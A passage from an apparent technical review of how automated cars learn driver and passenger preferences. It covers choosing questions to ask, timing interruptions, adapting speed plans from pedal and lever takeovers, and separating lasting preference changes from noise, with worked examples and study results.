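Engineers could test the calibration with simulated drivers whose true weights they know. A variance of 0.1 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.32, so roughly two thirds of the shifts made at that confidence should fall within 0.32 of the true change. If only one third do, that confidence score needs a larger variance. The researchers suggest giving the language model labelled examples, or using conformal prediction, which sets margins of error based on past mistakes. Engineers would also need remarks from real people, because simulated phrases made the language model look better than it was. They would need to repeat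 the test whenever they replaced the language model, which was GPT-4o in these experiments.

### When preferences change during the drive

QuickLAP assumes that a person's weights stay constant during one episode of driving, though they may differ between episodes. Weights can seem to change within an episode when they haven't. For example, a driver might steer far around two cones but pass close to a third because a lorry has pulled up alongside. The same weights can explain all three choices if the car has a feature for the distance to other vehicles. Without that feature, the driver seems to have stopped caring about cones.

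Other changes in preference are real, even within a single trip. A passenger who enjoyed a fast ride may start to feel sick halfway through. The rule for physical corrections adds up every correction and never discounts the early ones. If the passenger's first two corrections each raised the weight on speed by 0.5, later ones would have to lower it by 1 just to return it to its starting value, and the passenger would still feel sick.

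## Deciding when to ask the passenger

A passenger who picks the faster of two rides round a bend may be in a hurry or may dislike braking, and repeating the question won't show which. Active preference learning chooses the next pair of rides so that the answer narrows down, as far as possible, how much weight the passenger gives to each. Even a well-chosen question interrupts the passenger, so the car should ask only if the answer is likely to improve later rides enough to justify the interruption.

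### Choosing the pair of rides

Sadigh and colleagues score each possible pair by how much probability its answer should remove. For a given answer, the system multiplies each probability by the chance of that answer. The total falls below 100%, and the missing part is the volume removed. Because the system can't know the answer in advance, it averages the volume over the possible answers and asks about the pair with the highest average.

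Suppose that only the hurried passenger and the one who dislikes braking are still plausible, at 50% each. The system could ask about the bend again, or about a red light on a straight road. In the second case, the car approaches at 14 m/s or 8 m/s and starts braking 40 m before the line, which takes 2.45 or 0.8 m/s². With the same weights as in the earlier comparison example, the pairs score as follows:

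| Pair of rides | Hurried passenger picks the first | Passenger who dislikes braking picks the first | Volume removed | Information gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bend at 12 or 8 m/s | 79% | 83% | 0.31 | Under 0.01 bits |
| Red light at 14 or 8 m/s | 81% | 15% | 0.499 | 0.34 bits |
| Two identical rides | 50% | 50% | 0.500 | 0 bits |

Either answer about the red light would make one of the two passengers more than 80% likely. Asking about the identical rides would remove slightly more volume, because any answer halves both probabilities. But the two passengers would remain equally likely, so the system would learn nothing.

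*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan et al., 2019) proves that a pair of identical rides always gets the highest possible score for volume removed. The method works in practice because the search usually settles on a different pair, but that pair may still be very hard to choose between. For example, if a robot treats every speed up to 10 m/s as equally likely to be the passenger's favorite, it may ask whether they prefer 4.9 or 5.1 m/s. The answer would rule out half the range, but hardly anyone could tell the two speeds apart.

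They recommend choosing the pair with the highest information gain instead:

information gain = uncertainty about the answer − average uncertainty if the weights were known

One bit is the uncertainty of a coin toss. For identical rides, both terms are 1 bit, so the gain is zero. For the red light, they are 1 bit and 0.66 bits, so the gain is 0.34 bits. The formula favours questions whose answers the system can't predict but the passenger can give easily.

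Fifteen people tried both methods on a simulated car and a simulated throwing robot, and 12 tried them on a real robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each method in random order. They found the information-gain questions significantly easier in every task. In the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour the system learned from those questions. In separate tests with simulated users, adding an "about equal" option reduced wrong answers.

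An informative pair can also be unrealistic. For their simulations, Bıyık and colleagues searched 500,000 pairs generated with random controls, which few passengers would want in a real ride. Basu and colleagues built their pool of 7,000 pairs from 19 plausible reward functions in 40 traffic scenes, after discarding functions such as those that rewarded crashing. A company should likewise compare only rides it would be willing to offer. Even then, a passenger can't take both rides at once, so they would have to remember an earlier trip in different traffic or watch two animations without feeling the braking.

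### Needing fewer questions

Choosing questions well can greatly reduce how many are needed. In numerical tests, *Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences* (2026) compares a controller trained on 20 chosen comparisons with one trained on 280. On one measure of the resulting motion, the first averaged 8.48 and the second 8.86. No passengers took part, so the tests don't show whether people could have answered the 20 questions reliably.

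Engineers can also use recorded driving to help a planner learn a passenger's preferences from fewer samples. *Efficient Controller Learning from Human Preferences and Numerical Data* (2026) describes a way to do this with a rough model of human choices built from the recordings. The researchers tested it on a simulated passenger. With real people, the recordings could start the planner's search too far from what the passenger wants, since many people want the car to drive more defensively than they do.

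Mo and colleagues infer which trip a passenger prefers instead of asking. Their system measures the passenger's emotional state throughout each trip, and they assume that the passenger prefers the trip with the higher average score. Passengers don't have to recall and compare whole trips, but the researchers have tried the system only on simulated passengers.

### Asking which feature decided the choice

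Basu and colleagues get more from each comparison by also asking which feature was most responsible for the choice. They assume that people are more likely to name a feature if they care about it and the rides differ in it:

chance of naming a feature ∝ exp(β × weight × difference between the rides)

Here β measures how reliably people answer, and the weight and difference count as positive numbers. At the bend, with β set to 1, the two invented passengers would answer like this:

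| Feature named | In a hurry | Dislikes braking |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 52% | 15% |
| Sideways force | 26% | 20% |
| Braking | 22% | 65% |

Both would usually pick 12 m/s, so the choice alone is weak evidence of what the passenger dislikes. But if the passenger names braking, the chance that they dislike braking rises from 50% to about 75%.

Ten students with at least a year of driving experience tested this in a simulator. Each answered 20 plain comparisons and 20 with the extra question, and the researchers learned a separate reward function from each set. In ten new traffic scenes, participants chose the ride based on the comparisons with the extra question 74% of the time.

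Basu reports in her dissertation that richer questions speed up learning, and simulated users did need fewer of them. But the real participants answered the same number of each type, so the experiment can't show how many questions the method would save them. The richer set also required 40 answers instead of 20, so a fairer test of the effort saved would use 40 plain comparisons as the baseline.

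Participants didn't seem to mind the extra work. They rated the feature questions 5.8 out of 7 for usefulness and agreed that they would answer them to help the car learn. But they were volunteers in a laboratory, and passengers on their way to work may be less patient. The study also reports participants' opinions of the questions, but not how long they took to answer them.

The extra question may also help people compare the rides. In a pilot with a few users, the researchers estimated how consistently people chose the better ride. If one ride scored 0.5 higher than the other, their estimates imply that people would choose it 94% of the time with the extra question and 69% without it. Part of this difference may come from the choice of pairs, because the method with the extra question selected rides that differed in only a few features.

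People should be able to skip the feature question. In simulations with one set of true weights, allowing "I don't know" raised the probability assigned to nearly correct weights from 0.6 to 0.8 after 40 questions. When the researchers also made the system predict who would skip, that probability fell to 0.23. They suspect these predictions work badly with volume removal. When someone skips, the simplest approach is to keep their comparison and ignore the missing explanation.

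### When an answer is worth the interruption

Bıyık and colleagues also give a rule for when to stop asking questions. Their system scores each question by the information it should provide minus a penalty for asking it, and stops when even the best question has a negative score. They prove that, on average, further questions wouldn't provide enough information to outweigh their penalties.

However, engineers can't easily compare bits of information with a passenger's annoyance. A question can also provide information without improving the ride. At the bend, the hurried passenger and the one who dislikes braking both prefer 12 m/s, so the car gains nothing there by telling them apart. It is more useful to estimate how much discomfort the answer would prevent:

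value of a perfect answer = chance the profile is wrong × cost per trip × trips ahead

Suppose that driving with the wrong profile costs the passenger 2 points per trip, they have five trips ahead, and a question costs 1 point. The decision then depends on how confident the car is in its current profile:

| Confidence in the profile | Value of a perfect answer | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.30 × 2 × 5 = 3 | Ask |
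| 90% | 0.10 × 2 × 5 = 1 | No net gain |
| 95% | 0.05 × 2 × 5 = 0.5 | Don't ask |

Real answers are less valuable because people make mistakes. Suppose there are two possible profiles, and the passenger's answer identifies the right one 80% of the time. If the car is 70% confident in its current profile, following the answer reduces the chance of a wrong profile from 30% to 20%. That gains only 1 point, which equals the penalty for asking. If the answer were right only 70% of the time, it would be worth nothing, because the car would do just as well by keeping its current profile.

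The value of asking also depends on how many more trips the passenger will take. If the car is already 70% confident and the passenger will take only one more ride, a perfect answer is worth just 0.6 points, so the car shouldn't ask. Even for a commuter, engineers should count only the trips before the car would have learned the same thing from ordinary corrections.

The penalty for asking a question depends on the moment. If asking after the ride has a penalty of only 0.3 points, the car should ask even at 95% confidence, but if waking a passenger has a penalty of 5 points, it should not ask even at 70%. These numbers are invented, and companies would have to estimate real ones from complaints, corrections and dismissed prompts. A rough estimate would at least stop the car from asking about differences nobody would notice.

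### Evidence on timing

*When2Talk* (Hamid, Li and Liang, 2026) tested when a driverless car should speak to its passengers. Forty-one people aged 19 to 30 rode in a virtual-reality car while watching the road, doing a phone task with regular breaks, or watching a video. One version of the car announced every event immediately. The other announced some events immediately, delayed others by 20 seconds and did not announce the rest. Participants rated each message, or its absence, from 1 to 7. Each pair of numbers in the table lists the immediate version first and the selective version second.

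| Event | Selective version | Interruption | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing | Silent | 3.68 → 1.49 | 4.71 → 2.39 |
| Roadworks | Silent | 3.90 → 1.63 | 3.85 → 2.51 |
| Slight slowdown | Silent | 4.39 → 2.20 | 3.56 → 2.44 |
| Later arrival time | Delayed | 4.02 → 2.56 | 3.98 → 4.22 |
| Blocked drop-off point | Delayed | 4.34 → 2.51 | 5.10 → 4.78 |
| Emergency vehicle | Immediate | 1.90 → 2.46 | 5.88 → 5.93 |

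Overall, perceived interruption fell from 3.71 to 2.14, and usefulness fell from 4.51 to 3.71. Trust in the car's decisions about when to speak hardly changed. Staying silent significantly reduced usefulness, but delaying an update did not, so a car can often avoid interrupting passengers and still give them the information later. One participant was "comfortable with delay, but not with losing the update completely."

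Both versions announced the emergency vehicle in the same way, but people found the announcement slightly more intrusive in the selective version. A message may stand out more in a car that is usually quiet, though the experiment can't confirm this.

People who trusted self-driving cars less at the start also liked the selective version less. Some wanted the car to confirm briefly that it had noticed a pedestrian, even when they could see the pedestrian themselves. A quiet setting that suits a confident passenger may therefore worry a nervous one. These results are about announcements, however, and a question demands more because the passenger has to answer it.

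Drivers have less attention to spare than passengers. *ProVoice* (Susak, Liu and colleagues, 2026) summarises an earlier study by Semmens and colleagues that prompted drivers 2,734 times. Drivers reported more stress and less availability before junctions and roundabouts. Better times to prompt them included when they were driving straight ahead in light traffic.

Susak and colleagues had 19 people drive in virtual reality with an assistant that suggested parking places. Depending on its setting, the assistant asked for approval, acted unless the driver objected, or acted without asking. An algorithm used each driver's ratings to choose the next version. Mental demand fell over the session, but people were also getting used to the route. Each person completed 28 drives and answered a five-item questionnaire after each one, far more than a company could ask of its customers. One participant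 valued the chance to refuse a parking place, while another warned that questions could dangerously distract drivers.

The review *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) similarly reports that continuous messages can overload drivers, and that passengers in a road study preferred explanations in critical situations. People also preferred to hear an explanation before the car acted. That timing suits explanations, but just before a difficult manoeuvre would be a bad time to ask passengers about their preferences.

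Optional buttons let passengers give feedback without waiting to be asked. In *Do you trust your autonomous vehicle?*, Avgousti tested them with 36 people in virtual reality. Of three rides, most participants found the one with both buttons and explanations the least uncomfortable. Participants who liked the buttons also trusted the car more, but they may have liked the buttons because they already trusted the car. Spoken explanations didn't produce significantly more trust than written ones. Buttons that change the driving can lead to unnecessary interventions, so a button that only records a complaint such as "too sharp" would be a safer way to learn passengers' preferences.

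### Learning how much interruption someone accepts

Passengers differ in how many questions they will tolerate. A company could start with at most one question about taste per trip, asked after the ride. Passengers could raise or lower that limit, choose quiet periods such as the morning commute, or turn the questions off. Whatever the setting, the car should not ask questions in demanding traffic, because a nervous passenger may be watching the road and a supervising driver must watch it.

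The car can then adjust its estimate of how much of a burden questions are for this passenger. Quick answers after evening rides suggest that the burden is low at that time, while a request for fewer questions is strong evidence that it is high. If the estimate becomes so high that the car never asks, the car will also stop collecting evidence that the passenger has become more willing to answer. An easily visible setting lets passengers correct this themselves.

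Ignoring a question doesn't show how a passenger wants the car to drive, so the preference weights should stay the same. If someone ignores several questions during morning rides but answers in the evening, the car can reasonably stop asking in the morning. The car shouldn't keep asking until it gets an answer, since some drivers tapped any answer to clear Tesla's compulsory prompt from the screen.

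Missing answers can also distort the results for a whole fleet. Suppose 20 of 100 passengers dislike a new braking style, and half of those 20 answer the question but only a tenth of the other 80 do. The company would receive ten complaints and eight favourable answers, and might conclude that most passengers dislike the braking, although 80% don't.

### Requests that can't wait

A question about taste always has an acceptable default, which is to keep driving with the current profile, so the car can delay the question, drop it or send it to the passenger's phone after the ride. The car needs answers to other questions before it can continue, such as whether the passenger will accept a different drop-off point. These questions shouldn't count towards the limit on taste questions, and a quiet period shouldn't block them.

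Requests to the passenger differ in urgency. A car that detects a blocked drop-off point ten minutes before arrival can wait for a pause in conversation before asking. A Level 3 car that needs its driver to take over has to interrupt at once, with a signal that can't be confused with a request for feedback. A robotaxi can't rely on its passenger to take over. If nobody answers, it needs a safe default, such as stopping at the nearest suitable place or contacting a remote assistant.

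## Adjusting the car over repeated trips

A commuter who presses the accelerator at the same place every morning gives the car feedback without answering a question. The speed-control function in Porsche's test cars slowed the car early enough to reach a lower speed limit exactly at the sign, and sped up only after passing the sign for a higher one. It discarded drivers' corrections, so a driver who wanted to slow down later had to press the accelerator again on every trip.

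Changing the assisted driving function for everyone would have suited few people. In the on-road study by Schwager and colleagues, six of the 17 drivers made more than 80% of the corrections that delayed slowing for a lower speed limit. Each driver's habits also varied from place to place. In *Adjustment of an Assisted Driving Function Based on Driver-Initiated Takeovers*, Schwager, Svaral and colleagues (2024) concluded that drivers needed individual map updates. Schwager and colleagues therefore built a version that changes the speed only where a driver has intervened, and tested it on people who drove the same route several times.

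### From a takeover to a new speed plan

Copying a driver's speed exactly would also copy their mistakes. In one recording, the driver pressed the accelerator four times while the car was slowing for two lower speed limits in a row. The driver said they wanted to slow down later and more smoothly. But the first press came when the car had almost finished slowing for the first limit, and the second was much too strong. The car also slowed again after each release, so the recorded speed was jerky.

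The algorithm turns a pedal takeover into a new plan as follows:

1. It stretches the takeover backwards along the road. The end stays in place and the start moves earlier, which allows for the driver's reaction time.
2. It adjusts the stretched speeds so that they join the speed the car was doing just before.
3. It averages the result with the car's own plan, because annoyed drivers tend to press too hard.
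4. It smooths the average to remove any remaining jerks.
5. The car uses the new plan on the next drive, and the process repeats if the driver intervenes again.

The first three steps use these formulas:

d′ = d − α(d_end − d)

v′ = v + Δv × (1 − (d′ − d′_start) / L)

new plan = (old plan + v′) / 2

Here d is a position within the takeover, d_end is where it ends, and α, set to 0.5, controls the stretching. v is the driver's speed, and L is the length of the stretched takeover. Δv is the car's recorded speed at the new starting point minus its speed when the takeover actually began.

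Suppose the car plans a steady 80 km/h and the driver presses the accelerator from 100 m to 140 m, reaching 90 km/h:

| | Start | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position during the takeover | 100 m | 120 m | 140 m |
| Position after stretching | 80 m | 110 m | 140 m |
| Driver's speed | 80 km/h | 86 km/h | 90 km/h |
| New plan before smoothing | 80 km/h | 83 km/h | 85 km/h |

The second step changes nothing here, because the car was doing 80 km/h at both 80 m and 100 m. If it had been slowing down and was still doing 84 km/h at 80 m, the stretched takeover would have started with a sudden drop of 4 km/h. To smooth out that drop, the algorithm would have added 4 km/h at 80 m, 2 km/h at 110 m and nothing at 140 m.

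Stretching can be dangerous near a bend. If a driver accelerates just after leaving one, moving the start 20 m back could make the car speed up while still turning, so the algorithm stretches less near sharp curves. It also never moves the start by more than three seconds of driving, or about 67 m at 80 km/h, so that a long press can't affect too much of the road before it.

On the next drive, the car plans 85 km/h at the 140 m mark. If the driver accelerates to 90 km/h there again, the plan rises to 87.5 km/h, and a third time would bring it to 88.75 km/h, because each correction halves the remaining gap. A driver who pressed too hard and wanted only 85 km/h can stop after one correction, but one who meant 90 km/h has to keep pressing. One participant in the later study kept accelerating before higher speed limits, and Schwager concludes that the adjustments there were probably too cautious.

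Drivers can also change the set speed with a lever. The algorithm copies these changes directly, since drivers rarely overreact with the lever. It combines movements less than two seconds apart. If someone changes the set speed within four seconds of entering a new speed limit, the change applies from the sign onwards. In Schwager's example, a driver enters a 60 km/h stretch and chooses 70 km/h, so next time the car is set to exceed the limit from the start. Schwager leaves legal compliance to the developers of a commercial version.

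### Testing the adaptive function

Forty-six Porsche employees took part in the simulator study, and 43 produced usable results. All described themselves as regular users of driver assistance. They sat in a car cockpit on a moving platform and drove a 4.5 km rural road, which took about three and a half minutes. The road had no other traffic and the map had no errors, so the researchers could treat every intervention as a preference without classifying it first.

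After two introductory drives, participants drove three times with the ordinary function and three times with the adaptive one. They could intervene on the first two drives with each function, but not on the third. The researchers used the second ordinary drive to prepare the adaptive function's first plan, and updated the plan after each of the next two drives. They told participants that the functions adapted in some way, but not how the two differed.

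| Average result | Ordinary function | Adaptive function |
|---|---|---|
| General satisfaction, 1 to 5 | 3.69 | 4.27 |
| Satisfaction with the speed profile, 1 to 5 | 3.06 | 4.14 |
| Satisfaction with the number of interventions, 1 to 5 | 3.14 | 4.23 |
| Time under any intervention | 54.68% | 22.97% |
| Time under a set-speed intervention | 39.76% | 12.42% |
| Time under a pedal intervention | 22.32% | 12.04% |

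All these differences were statistically significant, and 40 of the 43 participants gave the adaptive function's speeds a higher rating. Of the three participants Schwager describes in detail, one slowed down in curves and never changed the set speed, while another sped up on most of the route. Both intervened less as the function adapted, so the same algorithm could adjust the plan in different directions for different people.

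### How much of the improvement came from learning

Every participant tried the ordinary function first, because the adaptive one needed their interventions to learn from. They may have rated the adaptive function higher partly because they had become more comfortable in the simulator. Schwager considers this effect limited, since the task was simple and participants had already driven five times before rating the first function. He also notes that customers would experience the two versions in the same order. This order makes the study realistic but leaves the cause of the improvement unclear. A control group could have driven the ordinary function in both halves of the session to measure the effect of growing more comfortable.

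Practice is a less convincing explanation for the drop in interventions. With each function, participants intervened slightly more on the second drive than on the first, and some said they had wanted to watch the function before correcting it. Familiarity alone might therefore have increased interventions. Their initial caution could have made the adaptive function look better on its first drive.

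The fall in intervention time from 54.68% to 22.97% exaggerates how much work the adaptive function saved. A set-speed intervention counts for as long as the changed speed stays active, so a driver who moves the lever once may register an intervention for 40% of the trip. This happens on every drive with the ordinary function, but the adaptive function carries the change over to later drives, and the researchers count only new changes. In this example, the adaptive function saves the driver one movement of the lever but lowers the measured intervention time by 40 percentage points.

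Pedal use is a fairer comparison because the researchers counted it the same way for both functions. It fell 46%, from 22.32% to 12.04% of driving time. The fixed order still affects this comparison, but the difference is large enough to suggest that the new plans made many corrections by drivers unnecessary.

It's less certain that each driver needed a personal plan. Eleven participants criticised the ordinary function for sticking rigidly to the speed limit and changing speed abruptly when the limit changed. A smoother default plan might have satisfied many of them without learning from each driver. The researchers could have tested this by also letting participants try a plan learned from someone else, or an average of everyone's plans. Some of the gain may also have come from letting the car exceed the limit, and a commercial version that obeyed the law would lose that part.

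The researchers chose the amount of stretching by applying the algorithm to sample interventions and judging the resulting speed plans by eye. They tested the algorithm as a whole, so the study doesn't show whether the stretching, averaging and smoothing each helped, or whether other settings would have worked better.

Porsche's participants were still intervening at their last opportunity. They had received only three updates, and more might have helped. *Accelerating the Evolution of Personalized Automated Lane Change through Lesson Learning* (2024) reports that a lane-change system needed an average of 13.8 rounds of learning in simulation before takeovers stopped. But some people may never settle on one speed. Five of Porsche's participants found the adaptive function's driving not smooth enough, and their recordings showed that they had intervened abruptly and sometimes braked where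 they had previously accelerated.

Drivers who took over less often tended to be more satisfied, but the relationship wasn't statistically significant for either general satisfaction (p = 0.096) or satisfaction with the speeds (p = 0.060). A company that monitored only takeovers could miss drivers who had stopped correcting the car but were still dissatisfied with it.

The single route is another limitation. It had no roundabouts or sharp turns, where drivers had often corrected the real car, because the simulator couldn't rotate far enough to reproduce them. The algorithm also can't help on a road the driver hasn't used before.

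In *Learning from Shared-Control Overrides*, Xu, Adouane and colleagues (2026) address this by having the system learn from the traffic situation instead of the location. They recorded one driver overtaking on a French motorway and trained the system on 140 overtakes in which the driver either had full control or pressed the accelerator to override the car. The system chooses one of three acceleration patterns, from almost steady speed to strong acceleration, then adjusts it using measurements such as the car's speed and its distance from the vehicle ahead.

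This method could in principle transfer to a new motorway. But Xu and colleagues evaluated it on recorded drives, which doesn't show whether the driver would like the result. They also left out every overtake in which the driver accepted the car's acceleration, so the training data contain no direct examples of when the car's usual behaviour was good enough.

### Accidental inputs and unexplained speeds

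Four participants made accidental inputs, such as pushing the lever the wrong way, and the car learned from them. The formulas help explain why a mistaken pedal press was hard to undo. Suppose an accidental press has raised the plan from 80 to 85 km/h. If the driver brakes to 80 km/h on the next trip, the new plan is 82.5 km/h, and after another correction it is 81.25 km/h. To get back to 80 km/h in one trip, the driver would have to slow to 75 km/h, which is slower than they want, and then switch the function back on.

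If the driver moves the lever by mistake, the result depends on how quickly they notice. If they reverse the movement within two seconds, the algorithm should combine the two movements and learn nothing. If they take five seconds at 80 km/h, the car will have travelled 111 m, and it may repeat the wrong speed over that distance on the next trip.

The full design Schwager proposes would have prevented many of these problems. It classifies each intervention, then changes the plan only if the driver intervenes consistently at the same place. The researchers left out both steps to keep the sessions short. Accidental pushes of the lever are unlikely to happen at the same place on several trips, so waiting for a pattern should filter out most of them.

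The most common complaint about the adaptive function was the lack of explanation for its behavior. Twelve participants mentioned this, and eight wanted an icon or a short text. The dashboard could show a speed limit and a set speed of 70 km/h while the car drove faster or slower because of something it had learned. Drivers who don't know the reason may reasonably suspect a fault.

Poor communication also affected the ratings. Only three participants preferred the ordinary function's speeds, but six gave it a higher rating for general satisfaction. Several people who preferred the adaptive function's speeds said they rated it lower overall mainly because of its lack of communication. The researchers had deliberately withheld an explanation to keep the comparison blind, so a product that included one might receive better ratings.

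### Controls for viewing and undoing what the car learned

Drivers need to be able to see what the car has learned, approve it, undo a single change and restore the original settings. The simulator study included none of these controls, so designers have to start from the complaints.

Schwager suggests explaining the function when a customer first switches it on, telling them at the start of a trip if the plan has changed, and marking altered speeds in the instrument display. The display should show the car's actual target speed, with a reason such as "slower here, based on your earlier trips". A map on the driver's phone could show every learned change, so the driver can check the details while parked.

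After a trip, the car could ask the driver to confirm a new plan before using it. For example, it might ask whether to take a certain bend at 65 instead of 70 km/h from now on. If the driver doesn't reply, the car should keep the old plan and leave the suggestion on the phone. This lets drivers catch an accidental input before it affects a later trip. Asking after every small update would be tiresome, so one confirmation could cover a place and a range of speeds. The car would ask again only before going outside that range.

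The car can't undo a takeover just by subtracting the change it made, because each plan is partly based on the previous one. Suppose an accidental press to 90 km/h raised the planned speed from 80 to 85 km/h, and a deliberate press to 90 km/h then raised it to 87.5 km/h. Subtracting the 5 km/h added by the accidental press would leave 82.5 km/h, but without that press, the deliberate one would have raised the planned speed to 85 km/h. The car therefore has to store each takeover and recalculate the plan without the one the driver wants to remove.

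A reset should restore the manufacturer's plan for one place, one route or everything. Schwager proposes storing each driver's speeds in a separate layer of the map, so the car can delete that layer without affecting the original plan or another driver's settings. Separate layers would also help when the manufacturer corrects a map error. If a driver had been speeding up because the map gave the wrong limit, the car should remove the learned change there and tell the driver why. Otherwise it could add the driver's old correction to the already corrected plan.

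## Telling a lasting preference from noise, mood and changed circumstances

After enough trips, a car that adapts to its driver will get feedback that contradicts what it has learned. Suppose a commuter's car has learned to take a certain bend at 70 km/h, and on three mornings in one week she brakes to 60 km/h there. She may want to take the bend more slowly from now on, in which case the car should change its plan. Or she may have braked only because it was raining. Preference drift is a change over time in what a person wants, and engineers have to distinguish it from other reasons feedback changes.

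| Reason | What might have happened at the bend | Data that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Error in expressing a preference | She braked harder than she meant to | Her feedback varies in both directions when the same ride is repeated |
| Context | It was raining, or her child was in the car | The change comes and goes with the weather, the passengers or the time available |
| Growing familiarity | She never liked 70 km/h but only now feels confident enough to correct the car | The change levels off after the early trips, and other new users show the same pattern |
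| A change of taste | She now prefers calmer driving | The change lasts in all conditions, and she also drives more slowly when she has full control |
| Influence from the car | Months of gentle driving elsewhere have made 70 km/h feel fast | People who got a differently tuned car at random change in a different way |

The car can easily record rain from its wipers and the number of people aboard from its seat sensors, but it may be unable to detect that someone is late unless they say so. Familiarity with the car and a change of taste both cause a lasting shift in feedback, so engineers need to compare the person with other new users to tell the two apart. One driver's log can't show how the car itself influenced her preferences, because it doesn't show what she would have wanted after months in a different car.

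### How consistently people rate the same ride

Two ratings can differ even if neither the ride nor the person has changed. In *Development and Evaluation of Comfort Assessment Approaches for Passengers in Autonomous Vehicles*, Su, Brooks and Jia (2023) showed ten people 27 simulated rides of about 30 seconds each. The rides came in three sets of nine, and each person watched a set twice before moving on to the next. After each ride, participants pressed a button, pressing harder the less comfortable they had felt, and then gave a rating from 1 to 7 on a phone. The phone ratings were more repeatable and less biased, although processing the button data could reduce the difference.

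A training exercise showed how much error comes from the button alone. The researchers named a number from 1 to 7, and participants pressed with the matching force. Although they weren't judging a ride, the force varied for the same number, mostly at the uncomfortable end of the scale. Some people occasionally pressed more softly for a higher number. Engineers should expect similar errors if they treat brake-pedal force as a measure of displeasure.

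The phone's advantage may be smaller than it looks. A seven-step scale hides small differences that a force sensor records, and participants may have remembered their earlier answers. They also sat on a stationary platform, so they were rating what they saw.

van Elburg, Gkentsidis and colleagues (2025), in *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving*, used a moving simulator that reproduced the recorded motion of a real car. Thirty-two people turned a knob between 0 and 10 throughout each ride to show how comfortable they felt. They experienced a calm and a dynamic driving style, with and without a pedestrian crossing, and took each of these four rides twice.

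The researchers describe most people's ratings as reasonably or well matched between the two rounds. They compared the ratings with dynamic time warping, which lines up similar curves even if someone reacted slightly later the second time. They discarded 18 of the 111 pairs of ratings, wholly or partly, as inconsistent. That share doesn't measure how unreliable people are, because the main cut-off was the 85th percentile of the differences, which about 15% of the pairs would have exceeded however consistent people were.

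Some of the worst mismatches were probably mistakes. Two people seem to have turned the knob the wrong way in one round, which would have given a learning system a strong signal in the wrong direction.

Expectations may also have affected the ratings. Before the last four rides, the researchers told participants that the car might now hit a pedestrian, although the rides were the same as before. One participant found an identical ride more aggressive and was surprised to learn that nothing had changed. A passenger who has just read about a robotaxi crash might react the same way, and the company could mistake this for a new preference.

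Both studies repeated the rides within one session, so they give some idea of momentary noise but can't show whether someone would give the same rating a month later.

### The same driving in different circumstances

A passenger can also rate identical braking differently depending on what is happening outside the car. In the study by van Elburg and colleagues, a pedestrian's presence made no significant difference to comfort in the calm driving style but doubled the loss of comfort in the dynamic one, although the car's accelerations were the same. If a passenger complains about firm braking only near pedestrians, the car should store that condition with the preference instead of softening every stop.

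Weather can also affect which driving style people find comfortable. In *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (Haselberger, Böhle and colleagues, 2024), people experienced four ways of steering along rural roads in a moving simulator, in clear weather and in rain. They generally preferred a more passive style, and found the sporty style less comfortable in the rain. Ten of the 42 participants dropped out because of motion sickness, so the results leave out some of the people with the most reason to dislike sporty driving.

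If a car's estimate of its passengers' preferences ignores the weather, it might shift toward caution each autumn and back again each spring, even if their lasting preferences stay the same.

### Few studies follow people over time

There is very little evidence on how preferred driving style changes over weeks or months. Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, note that studies with several sessions per person are scarce, especially for Level 2 systems. In their own simulator studies, 45 people completed five 25-minute drives over 9 to 13 days. Trust and the time drivers spent looking away from the road depended both on how much they had used the system and on whether they had encountered its limits. The number of trips alone is therefore a poor measure of familiarity. Two people with the same number of trips may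 feel differently about the car if it has suddenly handed back control to only one of them.

Nkusi and colleagues also describe earlier studies. In one field test, 15 drivers made ten trips with a Level 1 system, and their acceptance settled by the second drive and their trust by the fifth. In another study, 49 people used a more highly automated car on five consecutive days, and their trust grew even after an emergency handover. During four-week trials on limited-access roads, drivers became more likely to be distracted as the weeks passed.

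These studies measured trust, acceptance and attention, not how people wanted the car to drive. Since trust affects the driving style people prefer, their preferences may well shift during the first few trips, but nobody has shown this directly. A company could reasonably treat a passenger's profile as provisional for at least the first five trips.

On-road evidence is also limited. Haselberger and colleagues compare their work with 20 earlier studies of driving style, only two of which took place in ordinary traffic on real highways, and neither varied the weather. *Driver Visual Attention Before and After Take-Over Requests During Automated Driving* reports an experiment on public roads in which drivers had to take over four times. Their attention to the road didn't change significantly with repetition, but the experiment took one day, and the paper notes that the effect of several days'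 exposure is unknown.

### How quickly to forget old feedback

A car can follow a changing preference by giving old feedback less weight. A simple rule keeps a fixed share, k, of the old estimate after each trip:

new estimate = k × old estimate + (1 − k) × latest rating

Suppose that a single rating has random noise with a variance of 1, and call the variance of the noise in the estimate V. Once the estimate has settled down, its noise is the same before and after an update, so

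V = k²V + (1 − k)²

V = (1 − k) / (1 + k)

The typical error is the square root of V. If the preference suddenly changes, a share k of the change is still missing from the estimate after one trip, and kⁿ after n trips.

| Share of the old estimate kept per trip | Noise compared with a single rating | Share of a real change still missing after five trips |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.23 | 59% |
| 80% | 0.33 | 33% |
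| 70% | 0.42 | 17% |
| 50% | 0.58 | 3% |

Suppose the commuter's preferred speed at the bend has dropped from 70 to 60 km/h, and each trip measures it with a typical error of 5 km/h. If the car gives its old estimate 90% of the weight when it updates after each trip, it will still plan 65.9 km/h on average after five trips. With a weight of 50%, it would plan 60.3 km/h on average. But if her preference hadn't changed, noise would typically put the car's estimate off by 2.9 km/h with the 50% weight, compared with 1.1 km/h with the 90% weight.

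The best setting depends on how quickly preferences really move. If a preference takes a small random step between trips, the best value of k satisfies:

(typical step / typical noise)² = (1 − k)² / k

With noise of 5 km/h, keeping 90% of the old estimate after each trip is best if the preferred speed typically moves about 0.5 km/h between trips. Keeping 50% is best only if it moves about 3.5 km/h, which would be an unusually large change for one bend. A company could estimate the noise from rides that people repeat on the same day, and the drift from rides they repeat weeks later.

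This rule could also link separate drives for a method such as QuickLAP, which treats preferences as fixed within each drive. However, no single value of k suits a preference that stays the same for months and then changes suddenly, for example after a frightening near miss.

### Responding to lasting changes

One remedy is to change the plan only after repeated objections. Suppose a contented driver objects by chance on 20% of trips, while a driver whose preference has really changed objects on 80%. Over three trips, different rules would work as follows:

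| Rule for changing the plan | Wrong change for the contented driver | Correct change for the other driver |
|---|---|---|
| Any objection | 49% | 99% |
| At least two objections | 10% | 90% |
| Three objections | 1% | 51% |

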